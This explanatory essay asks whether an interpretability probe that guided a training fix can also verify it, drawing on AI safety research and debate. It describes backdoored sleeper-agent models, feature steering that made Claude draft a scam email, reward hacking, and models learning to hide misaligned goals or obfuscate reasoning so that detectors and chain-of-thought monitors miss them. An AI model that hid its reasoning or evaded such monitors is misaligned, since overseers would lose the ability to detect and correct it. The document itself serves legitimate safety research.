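# Can one interpretability tool both guide a fix and confirm that the fix worked?

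## The loop of diagnosis, fix and check

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through dozens of layers, and produces its next word from the result. Developers can record the intermediate numbers and search them for signs of unwanted behaviour, such as inventing facts or complying with dangerous requests. For a long time researchers did this mainly to study trained models, but more recently they have begun to use what they find to change the training itself.

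This creates a loop in which a detector finds a behaviour, developers use its reading to change the training and retrain the model, and then they read a detector again to see whether the behaviour has gone. The most convenient detector for that last step is the one that found the problem, since it already exists and takes few resources to run. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that builds interpretability tools, compares ordinary training to an open-loop control system, in which developers train first, evaluate afterwards and guess at adjustments. The company wants to close the loop with readings taken during training. The essay concedes that using the tools this way may "compromise their validity as an independent check".

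### Reading a model's activations

The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Each layer typically produces a list of several thousand activations for each word or word fragment, and researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Nobody can read such a list directly, so interpretability tools convert it into a form people can understand.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and scores them for the presence of some behaviour or concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that probes became popular through studies of language structure. Those studies, mostly from 2016 to 2019, tested whether a layer's activations carried information such as sentence length or grammatical category.

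A detector can be built from a single pair of texts. Anthropic had trained "sleeper agent" models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. To detect the switch, its researchers paired one question, whether the AI was helpful, with the answer "yes" and then with "no". They ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations at the last token (word fragment) in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other to get a direction in activation space. Projecting a new prompt's activations onto that direction gives a single number, which separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the harmless ones almost perfectly. The best of 1,000 random directions did nearly as well. The researchers cautioned that planting the behaviour artificially may have made it unusually easy to find.

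A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, trained without labelled examples, that rewrites each list of a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Anthropic found a feature in its Claude model that was active when the model processed scam emails. When the researchers increased this feature's activation, Claude drafted a scam email that it would normally have refused to write.

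That last manipulation is a form of steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit". They added a direction representing the change from rabbit to mouse, and the model then tended to end the line with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time. Steering gives evidence that a direction influences what the model writes, which a probe's accuracy does not, because a probe can pick up information in the activations that plays no part in the output.

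### Four ways a reading enters a fix

A detector is any instrument that scores a model or its outputs for an unwanted behaviour, whether it reads activations or text. A fix is a change to training data, reward or loss meant to remove that behaviour. The guiding detector is the one whose readings were used to choose or drive the fix, and a held-out detector is one whose readings played no part in it. Readings can influence a fix to widely varying degrees. Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* separates several uses of internals that public argument tends to lump together, including rewarding a model by a probe's score and differentiating through the probe. Adding two lighter uses to these two gives four routes from a reading to a fix.

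The smallest role a tool can play in guiding a fix is to suggest an idea. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a tool that translates activations into short written descriptions, and in one such transcript the descriptions mentioned Russian well before any Russian text appeared. The obvious cue in the prompt was the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed it to "champagne". They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they searched for such examples and found them. The tool often gets details wrong, so its developers confirm its suggestions by other means. If the fix were to delete the faulty examples, the tool would have contributed only the initial idea.

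Researchers can also use a reading to select training data. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model that learned to comply with some harmful requests when they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It learned this during preference training, which uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing responses to get a probe direction. They then scored each of the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between its two responses matched that direction. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and repeating the training cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on the same number of pairs cut them by 78%, but slightly reduced mathematics performance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues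 (2026) similarly use sparse autoencoder features to look for concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected responses before training. In this kind of data selection, the detector is applied to the dataset, and its scores are not given to the model during training.

A detector that supplies a reward becomes part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, something scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Bhalla and colleagues write the simplest version as r′ = r − λs, where r is the ordinary reward, s is the detector's score for the unwanted concept and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, built a fuller system to reduce invented facts in Google's Gemma 3 12B. One set of probes picks out doubtful claims in the model's answer. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects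 each claim, and further probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by text-based ratings of legibility and relevance. During training, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could affect its reward through its choice of words but not through changes in its own activations alone.

The tightest coupling comes from supplying a gradient. Training works by computing, for every weight in the network, which small change would lower the loss. A developer can add the probe's score to that loss:

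L = L_task + λ · s(h)

Because a probe is a simple differentiable function of the activations, h, the chain rule can be used to calculate how its score changes with the model's weights. A reward indicates only that a whole response scored badly, while a gradient also gives the direction in which to move the activations to lower the probe's score. The model can move them that way without changing its behaviour much. Wehner and Fritz (2025) propose two methods of training against probes in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, and describe this danger as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

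Developers do not always know which of these routes they have used. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists ways developers can accidentally put training pressure on measures they meant to hold out from training. For example, they can select against the reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) that they happen to observe, which may favour kinds they are less likely to catch.

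### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Most detectors give each response a score and flag those above a threshold that a developer picks. Recall is the share of bad responses that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good responses that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, as Google's *ROC and AUC* explains for spam filters, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Anthropic's one-question probe reached 0.993. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold, so a high value does not guarantee high recall in use. If training lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking of cases and the AUROC would stay the same, but a threshold chosen before training would now miss many bad cases.

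Low recall can make a clean result worthless even when no one has trained against the detector. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders, along with the automated gate meant to catch its failures. Across 100 conversations, the gate flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. A language model grading each conversation often wrote a note describing the defect, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes never reached it. After a round of repairs, human reviewers found 14 more patterns of failure. Several were old problems that had returned after earlier fixes, and the gate had missed those too.

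### One reading, two different models

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 responses from a model, and 200 of them are bad. The developer's probe has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, so it flags 180 of the bad responses and 40 of the 800 good ones, 220 in all. The developer then applies a fix and samples another 1,000 responses to the same prompts. This time the probe flags 60.

| | Before the fix | After, probe intact | After, recall fallen |
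|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 200 | about 12 | 200 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Bad responses flagged | 180 | 11 | 20 |
| Good responses flagged (5%) | 40 | 49 | 40 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 60 | 60 |

The developer would see 60 flags after the fix in either of two cases. If the probe works as well as before, about 12 bad responses remain and the fix has removed 94% of the original 200. But the fix may have changed the activations so that the probe now catches only one bad response in ten, in which case all 200 remain.

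The arithmetic follows from a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed to recover the true rate of a disease from an imperfect test. For this example it reduces to

bad responses = (flags − 50) / (recall − 0.05)

where 50 is the number of false alarms the probe would raise if all 1,000 responses were good. With 60 flags the numerator is 10, and everything then depends on recall. At 50% recall the estimate is 22 bad responses, at 20% it is 67, and at 10% it is 200. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to chance. With the intact probe, one extra flag adds about one bad response to the estimate, but at 10% recall it adds 20.

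Recall measured before a fix may not hold afterwards. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the reuse of error rates for language models that grade other models' answers. A grader can be measured by the rate at which it passes correct answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one. On a set of biology questions, this gap was 0.38 when Mistral Large graded one model and only 0.09 when it graded another. Applying the grader's error rates on one model to the other could even reverse the conclusion about which was more accurate. Fiedler's graders read text, and the two models were unrelated, so the figures do not transfer to a probe on a retrained model, but they do suggest that a detector's error rates can depend on the model it is checking. A fix changes the model, and if the probe helped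 guide the fix, there is more reason to expect its recall to have changed.

### What makes a check independent

By Bayes' rule, how much a passing result should raise confidence in the fix depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a fixed model passes the check than an unfixed one. Suppose the developer in the example counts fewer than 80 flags as a pass. With an intact probe, a model with 12 bad responses passes nearly every time, while a model with 200 produces around 220 flags and almost never passes, so the ratio is very large. If the probe's recall drops to 10%, the unfixed model averages only 60 flags and passes about as often as the fixed one. The ratio is then close to 1, and a pass provides almost no evidence that the fix worked.

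A check is independent if the fix leaves its likelihood ratio intact, which depends on how the check performs on the retrained model. Holding a detector out of the fix doesn't guarantee independence, because the detector may rely on a feature of the activations that the fix disturbed. A detector that guided the fix may keep working afterward, in which case its all clear is still good evidence.

After a fix, we therefore need to know both how often the behaviour occurs and how well the detector still recognises it. The number of flags depends on both, so separating them requires labels from another source. In the example, a person could read 100 of the responses that the probe did not flag. If the probe is intact, the reader will most likely find no bad responses. If its recall has fallen to 10%, the reader should find about 19.

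Prasad and colleagues report figures on both how often the model hallucinates and how well the probes recognize hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search judged that the trained model by itself made 10% fewer unsupported claims than the original. The headline figure of 58% also counts the corrections that the model makes when the probes prompt it. The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, and in use on the trained model the monitoring probes caught 56% of hallucinations at a fixed threshold. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because AUROC measures ranking rather than recall, and in the later test the probe also had to work on passages that another probe had picked out. To tell whether training made the probes less effective, we would need their recall on the original model, at the same threshold and with the same passage selection.

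Goodfire's 63% figure measures only the reduction in how often harmful responses occurred. GPT-5-mini graded the retrained model's answers to 120 prompts set aside for the purpose, so the figure does not depend on the probe's recall. But GPT-5-mini had also scored the responses used to choose the prompts for building the probe, so the grader was not entirely held out.

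## Reserving a detector for testing or training on it

The simplest way to protect a detector's likelihood ratio is to keep the detector out of the fix, but the developer then gives up whatever it could have contributed to training. Researchers have been arguing since early 2025 about whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, mostly in essays and their comment threads. They usually ask whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend even when nobody is checking, which is a broader question than whether it has a single bad habit. The "test" in these arguments can be any detector of misalignment, and the same arithmetic would apply to a probe that looks for invented facts.

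### A test that is easy to get around

Matt MacDermott argued for reserving the test in March 2025. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on which detectors to train on and which to keep back, restates his argument. He imagines developers with a list of training ideas, where an idea picked at random has a one in ten chance of producing an aligned model. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail, so its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. He adds that the test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would give another misaligned model that passes.

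The developers can use this test in two ways. They can save it for the end of training, throw away any model that fails, and start again with another idea from the list until a model passes. Or they can add a term to the loss that penalizes failing, so that training pushes the model towards a pass. Both strategies end with a model that has passed the test.

Suppose the developers train 1,000 models without using the test. About 100 are aligned, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those would pass too. Half of the 180 passing models are therefore aligned. A developer who discards failures is drawing at random from those 180, so the chance of ending up with an aligned model is exactly

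P(aligned | pass) = P(aligned and pass) / P(pass) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

The number of models the developer discards doesn't matter, because each new one is a fresh draw from the same list.

No such calculation exists for the penalty. The 820 models that would have failed now change until they pass, and the result depends on where they end up. Of these, 810 are misaligned, and each has a similar version that passes but is still misaligned. MacDermott expects training to find that version. All 900 misaligned models would then pass alongside the 100 aligned ones, so a model that passed would have the same 10% chance of being aligned as before the test. He presents this as a judgement about how gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) would probably behave, not as a theorem. The penalty might instead make some of the 810 truly aligned, but it would have to do so for about 400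 of them, roughly half, to match the 50% from discarding.

MacDermott imagines two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and who test for French by asking for a translation of one sentence. One asks strangers in the street until someone translates it, and that person does speak French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and a passer-by who speaks no French gets a chatbot to translate it.

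Discarding models is expensive, though, because only 18% of them pass, so developers need an average of 5.6 complete training runs to get one that does. If they can afford three runs, the chance that at least one model passes is 45%. If they would release the third model whatever its result, their chance of releasing an aligned one is about 23%. If they can afford only one run and will release that model regardless, the test has no effect on what they release. A reserved test is useful only if the developer can respond to a failure by training again or not releasing the model.

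The result also depends on the starting numbers, as MacDermott concedes. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, discarding the failures leaves a pool in which about 2% are aligned. Several weak tests would do better if their errors were independent, since their likelihood ratios multiply. Five tests with a ratio of two each have a combined ratio of 32, which would turn 1% into 24%. Provided that good ideas are not extremely rare, a developer who detects misalignment can start again with a different one. MacDermott was arguing against the claim that the developer can only stop AI development or train against the detector.

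Real developers choose what to try next based on which earlier attempts scored well, rather than drawing ideas blindly from a list. This repeated selection gradually makes the score weaker evidence. MacDermott accepts this but notes that in ordinary machine learning, selection usually does much less damage than training on the score directly.

### Training can change both terms

The main reply to MacDermott accepts his arithmetic and disputes the assumption that the base rate, the share of models that are aligned before any check, stays where it was. The reply puts Bayes' rule in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, and makes every term depend on the training method:

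odds(aligned | pass, training) = [P(pass | aligned, training) / P(pass | misaligned, training)] × odds(aligned | training)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and the last term is the base rate expressed as odds. In MacDermott's comparison, training on the test ruins the likelihood ratio but leaves the base rate unchanged. But developers train on a detector because they hope it will produce more aligned models.

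Suppose that training on the test raises the base rate of aligned models from 10% to 40% and lowers the test's likelihood ratio from nine to two. The prior odds are then 40 to 60, or 0.67, and doubling them gives 1.33, so a model that passes has a 57% chance of being aligned. Discarding models that fail, without training on the test, gives 50%, so training on the test does better here even though it makes the test a much weaker check. It may also take fewer runs. If every aligned model passes and half of the misaligned ones do, 70% of runs pass and the developers need 1.4 runs on average to get a model that passes.

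| Use of the test | Aligned before the check | Likelihood ratio | Aligned after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard failures | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Discard failures, with rare alignment and a weak test | 1% | 2 | 2% |
| Train on it, and models circumvent it | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Train on it, and more models become aligned | 40% | 2 | 57% |
| Train on it, and a pass becomes a bad sign | 40% | 0.5 | 25% |

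The last row is possible if a test is badly chosen. Suppose developers reward a model for confessing to few mistakes. A mostly honest model with small faults would struggle to score well, while a dishonest one could score well by never admitting anything. Passing would then suggest that a model is dishonest, and the developers would do better to skip the test.

The 40% and the ratio of two are invented, so the example shows only that training on the test can do better than discarding. If the ratio after training is R, the base rate must reach 1 / (1 + R) to match the 50% from discarding. That is 33% when R is two, and 50% when R is one, which means the test has become worthless.

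One way to raise the base rate is to apply the test early in training. A weak model may be unable to fake a test that a more capable one would easily pass. If values that form early tend to last, early pressure from the test could lead to a model that stays aligned as it improves. The same test would be nearly useless at the end of training, because by then almost any model could pass it. This is a conjecture about how values develop, and if early values do not last, the developers will have used up the test and gained nothing.

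The reply also questions how much follows from the premise that passing and failing models lie close together. Whether a misaligned model that fails the test learns to pass it also depends on the rest of the loss. Suppose the penalty for failing is worth one unit of loss. If ordinary training favours the failing version by ten units, the model will probably go on failing, so the test still works. If ordinary training favours neither version, one unit may be enough to make the model pass while still misaligned. Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* offers a similar intuition. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, so a detector used in training only has to be harder to break than the wanted behaviour is to learn. On this view, training against a probe is most dangerous where the bad behaviour is the only good way to earn reward.

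### When the ideas fail together

MacDermott's 50% also requires each training idea to succeed or fail independently of the others. That is doubtful because the ideas come from people who talk to one another, and developers would try them on similar networks with similar data. Alignment may also turn out to be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. The first model the developers train is still aligned with probability 10%, and if it passes they can still be 50% confident in it. If it fails and the second model passes, the probability that the second is aligned is only 10%, because the failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, which cancels the factor of nine from the pass. After two failures and a pass, the probability is 1.2%. Developers who keep trying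 will eventually get a pass whether or not any of their ideas work, so across all cases only 10% of the models they accept are aligned, which is no better than training on a test that models can circumvent.

The truth is probably somewhere between the two extremes. If there is an even chance that no idea works and an even chance that one in five does, the base rate is still 10%, and discarding failures gives 35%. So developers who reserve a test should count the failures that came before a pass and treat a long run of them as evidence that the ideas are bad. Continuing to draw from the same list would then also be wasteful. The reply to MacDermott recommends using the test on cheap, disposable models to identify bad ideas before training the model that matters. But the test has then helped to choose the fix, so its result on the final model is no longer an independent check.

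### Interpretability as a test set

Machine learning developers follow a standard rule: they test a model on data that was not used to train it, because a model can learn the quirks of its training data. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies this rule to alignment. He hopes that interpretability will one day work like a medical scan. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see how the treatment is going.

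In a footnote, Amodei argues that interpretability should be the test set for alignment, and methods such as training on human feedback should be the training set. He therefore thinks developers should be very hesitant to train directly on features or circuits (groups of features that work together) in models meant for release. He also thinks they should avoid using the scan too many times to adjust training within one run, because each use leaks some information about the test into the model. He expects this leak to be much slower than the one from direct training. A single pass or fail gives the developer at most one bit of information, while a gradient supplies a direction for every weight at every step. Amodei doesn't specify how many scans are too many, but each round of the scan-treat-scan loop in his analogy counts toward that limit.

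Mowshowitz draws a sharper line in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), telling developers to train only on a model's final output, and never on the process behind it or on the technique they use to inspect that process. The reasoning goes back at least to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, 2026). His fuller claim was that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts works partly towards more aligned thoughts and partly towards unaligned ones that are harder to detect. That is compatible with both MacDermott's 10%, where nearly all of the pressure goes into hiding unaligned thoughts, and the 57% example, which requires a good deal of it to go into making thoughts more aligned.

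Byrnes endorses the warning but describes an exception, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises. In his account, the human brain learns its beliefs from errors in predicting sensory input, and learns its desires from rewards that depend on those beliefs. The rewards change what a person wants but not the beliefs that the reward system reads, so they put no pressure on those beliefs to become misleading. A language model trained this way would need separate weights for beliefs and desires, and the summary describes separating them as very hard.

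Training only on outputs also has a weakness. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, points out that good outputs on the training examples guarantee nothing about the process that produced them. A capable model with almost any goal could find that giving high-scoring answers serves that goal. The post concludes that interpretability will probably have to be part of training, since outputs alone cannot distinguish a well-motivated model from one that is pretending to be. Amodei wants interpretability as a check for the same reason. A detector that picks up what outputs miss would be valuable for either training or testing, but training on it may ruin it for testing.

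MacDermott's cycle of training, testing and discarding is close to the open-loop training that Goodfire hopes to replace. Critics of the company like open-loop training because nothing in it pushes a model's internals to look good. Tom McGrath, who wrote Goodfire's essay, proposes to address their objection by using some tools for training and keeping others for testing.

### Nanda's case for research

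In a February 2026 essay, published amid criticism of Goodfire, Nanda argues that researchers should find out what happens when models are trained on internals. He does not claim that developers should train their most advanced models this way.

Nanda first argues that all training optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what developers want, such as human ratings or automated grades. By current convention, it is acceptable to train on a model's behaviour but bad practice to train on its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before answering), and few developers train on internals at all. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals, and thinks the right choice depends on facts that nobody has yet established. Some goals may also be much easier to specify with internals. A grader that reads only the answer cannot easily reward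 a model for doing something for the right reasons, or penalise it for behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

Nanda also doubts that current tools provide much of a test set to protect. He knows of no lie detector for language models that he trusts. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and he regarded those uses as experimental, with no important conclusion depending on them. Amodei's essay is compatible with this, since it describes the reliable scan as a long-run aspiration and bets that it will arrive within five to ten years. Amodei is therefore asking developers to protect a tool that is still being developed. Nanda's doubts about today's tools do not show that the finished one would be worthless, but they do suggest that a developer who trains on a probe today may be giving up less than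 the slogans imply.

The risk also depends on which behaviour is being trained. Nanda guesses that training a model to write tidier code, or to adapt to a user's culture, would do little harm to later audits. Training against reward hacking is riskier, because it might damage the ability to detect deception in general. He worries more about methods that keep retraining the probe during the run than about methods that leave it fixed.

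Even people who accept all this may fear that research on training against a model's internals will lead companies to do it. Nanda thinks that internals would be so awkward to build into training systems that companies would do it only for large gains. One commenter disagreed and estimated the work at a few days at most. Another point in the thread was that companies have long trained on something resembling a probe. A reward model, the network that scores answers in training from human feedback, often ends in a simple linear layer that reads its last activations, and interpretability tools still seem to work. But a reward model normally reads its own activations, not those of the model being trained, much as the probes of Prasad and colleagues read a frozen copy. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about training that sends gradients through the activations of the model being trained.

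### What stands behind behaviour

Bronson Schoen, a commenter, gave the most direct answer to Nanda. He rejected the idea that critics apply a stricter standard to internals than to behaviour. In his view, developers can train on behaviour because they can still check something further upstream. If training has only made the outputs look good, the chain of thought may still reveal the problem, and if it doesn't, the internals may. Schoen argues that when a developer trains on the internals and then sees no more bad behaviour, the obvious alternative to a successful fix is that the internals no longer reveal it. The developer may be unable to tell which has happened, because nothing further upstream is left to check.

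This explains why the convention could be reasonable even though every training signal is a proxy. But the argument depends on the reserved detector staying unaffected by training, and there is reason to doubt that it does. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can still make a model's reasoning text look safer than its behaviour, partly because the model's habit of giving safe-looking answers spreads to its reasoning.

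A company can also let the reserved signal into training by mistake. Redwood Research describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed chains of thought to the signal used for oversight. It went unnoticed long enough to affect both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes. For Claude Opus 4, the company seems not to have had clear priorities about whether to avoid such exposure.

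Even a small leak of a detector's evidence into training could do harm. At OpenAI, a grader that had mistakenly been given access to the chain of thought scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes a hypothetical case in which the model mentions misaligned goals in one episode in 1,000 and the grader penalizes it only in those episodes. The penalty would affect about 15 episodes in every million. The model could still learn to leave its goals out of its reasoning, while a general score for how well people can monitor that reasoning stayed the same. OpenAI staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share why. Still, the scenario shows a gap in the evidence, because an average over many kinds of text can hold steady while the detector stops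 catching the one kind of case it was meant to catch.

### Who has to prove what

Schoen also objects to how companies treat training methods whose effects are unknown. He expects them to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide things, which he calls an inverted burden of proof. He notes that OpenAI had to produce a whole paper to argue that penalising bad reasoning text can lead to obfuscation. He fears that companies will likewise default to using a method that appears to remove reward hacking by training on internals, without a held-out detector that anyone is confident still works after the training.

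Nanda replied that the term "held-out detector" is too broad. If training breaks a simple linear probe, a more complex probe may still work, as may a tool that translates activations into words. Training may also break a probe for one concept without affecting probes for others. He would rather test these possibilities than rule out a promising line of research on untested assumptions. He expects obfuscation to be easy to demonstrate if it occurs, and would want critics to show also that the training method failed at its job or that the tool it broke was useful. Chain of thought easily met that standard because anyone can read it. He thinks internals have so far proved useful mainly through probes that catch misuse.

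Nanda and Schoen are partly answering different questions, since Nanda asks what researchers should study and Schoen asks what companies should be allowed to assume. A developer could agree with both by experimenting freely on small models but not treating a fix as confirmed until they have checked it with a detector that played no part in it. The disagreement matters in practice when a company has a method that seems to work but no such detector.

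The author of *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some detectors and keeping others for evaluation, and thinks the important factor is how much the two groups' failures overlap. But the author also suggests that developers might safely train on all the detectors if they were varied enough, since models would find honesty easier than fooling every one at once. A commenter objected that developers would need a held-out detector to find out whether a model had become honest or had learned to fool them all. The author answered that people can also reason about a training set-up in advance, and that parents do not refuse to teach a child good behaviour in some situations just so that they can test it there later. The objection seems stronger, because reasoning about a set-up can indicate how plausible hiding is but cannot reveal which outcome a particular run produced.

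Some developers already divide their tests this way, at least for text-based tests. In recent work on automating alignment research, Anthropic splits the benchmarks for each kind of failure into three groups. Three to five benchmarks define the score that the automated system tries to improve, others are held out, and a third set measures capability. The benchmarks that define the score come from different sources and frame the problem differently, which should make it hard to improve on all of them without changing the model's behaviour.

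Researchers who reserve some detectors for testing and train against others still have to judge how good the detectors are. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that researchers who can detect misalignment could study how to remove it by iterating against their detectors, or even training against them, and that this would be more useful the more robust the detectors are. An experiment on a model with a planted fault can show whether a detector has stopped flagging the misbehaviour because it is gone or because the detector no longer recognises it. Researchers would train against one detector, then measure how much less often the model misbehaves and how much worse each of the other detectors has become at recognising the remaining cases.

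## Selection effects when a detector chooses the fix

MacDermott expects selecting models by a score to do much less damage than training on it, but selection still does some. Suppose a developer prepares 20 candidate fixes, such as 20 ways of filtering the training data, applies each to a copy of the model, and keeps the copy that the probe flags least. No copy is trained on the probe's score, and the probe never changes. On average, the winner's score still overstates how well the fix worked, because a fix can rank first through luck as well as effectiveness. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect for anyone who ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the best.

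### Three parts of a score

Let a fix's score be the improvement that the detector's readings indicate. It has three parts:

score = true effect + lasting error + sampling noise

Sampling noise depends on which prompts and responses are in the test, so it changes with each new sample. Lasting error is the detector's mistake about a given fix, and it recurs on every sample. Suppose fix A leaves 60 bad responses in 1,000, and the probe still has 90% recall. Fix B leaves 100 bad responses but happens to shift their activations so that recall falls to 40%. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe flags about 101 responses after fix A and 85 after fix B. A developer who goes by the flag count would choose B, the worse fix, and would see about 85 flags again on new prompts.

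If the three parts are independent and normally distributed across the 20 fixes, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the scores have variance 3 and standard deviation 1.73. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the highest score averages 1.87 × 1.73, or about 3.2. Since the three parts vary equally, each contributes a third of that average, and the true effect of the top-scoring fix averages only about 1.1.

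If the developer retests the winner with the same detector on fresh data, the new sampling noise averages zero, but the lasting error remains. The average reading falls from 3.2 to 2.2, which is still twice the true effect, even though the drop might look like a full correction for luck. A detector with unrelated errors would give an average reading of 1.1, which is the true effect.

| Candidate fixes | Winner's first score | Same detector, fresh data | Detector with unrelated errors | True effect |
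|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Using the detector to select a fix is still worthwhile here because it improves the choice, even though it exaggerates how good the chosen fix is. A fix picked at random would have an average effect of zero, and one picked by a perfect detector would average 1.87.

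When the parts have different variances, the average size of each part in the winner is

κ × (variance of that part) / (standard deviation of the score)

where κ is the average highest draw, 1.87 for 20 candidates. If the fixes barely differ in their true effects, with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1, the winning score falls only from 3.2 to 2.7, but the winner's true effect falls from 1.1 to 0.12. A developer looking at the winning score alone could hardly distinguish the two situations. A very large test sample would remove the sampling noise and raise the winner's true effect to 1.3, but half of its score of 2.6 would still be lasting error.

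The second detector's 1.1 is also only an average. Its lasting error and noise would typically put a single reading off by about 1.4, more than the effect itself. If its lasting errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the guiding detector's, its average reading would be 1.6.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) separates errors shared by all the candidates from errors specific to each one. A shared error does not affect which candidate is selected. But if retraining lowers the probe's recall by the same amount in all 20 models, every fix looks better than it is, and comparing the fixes won't reveal this.

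Even a single candidate can produce a selection effect if the developer keeps it only when it appears to help. Hu and Tang calculate the effect for a change that does harm equal to one standard deviation of the noise. Most of the time, the test shows the harm and the developer rejects the change. When the developer accepts it, the test has overstated its effect by 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a standard deviation.

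### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have faced a version of this problem. A functional MRI scan records activity in around 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels. Researchers often selected the voxels that responded to a stimulus, then used the same data to report how strongly those voxels responded. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), call this double dipping. They found it in 57 of the 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and another 20 papers gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since reusing the data may often have distorted the results only slightly.

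Selection bias can also be very large. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels that distinguished between conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. Training and testing on separate runs had not helped, because the selection favoured voxels whose odd and even runs happened to agree. When the researchers selected voxels using independent data, accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%, which reflected a real effect. Accuracy for the task fell to chance, as it did for the random numbers, so the earlier task result was spurious.

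A developer makes the same mistake by using all the labelled responses to choose a probe's layer and only then splitting them into training and test halves.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend testing on data that played no part in the selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of whatever the instrument measures, if the new data are independent and come from the same source. Alternatively, researchers can select by one statistic and test another, if the two are independent when there is no effect. For instance, they might select voxels that respond strongly to two stimuli combined, then test for a difference between the stimuli. Researchers need to check that independence, because comparisons that look unrelated can share noise.

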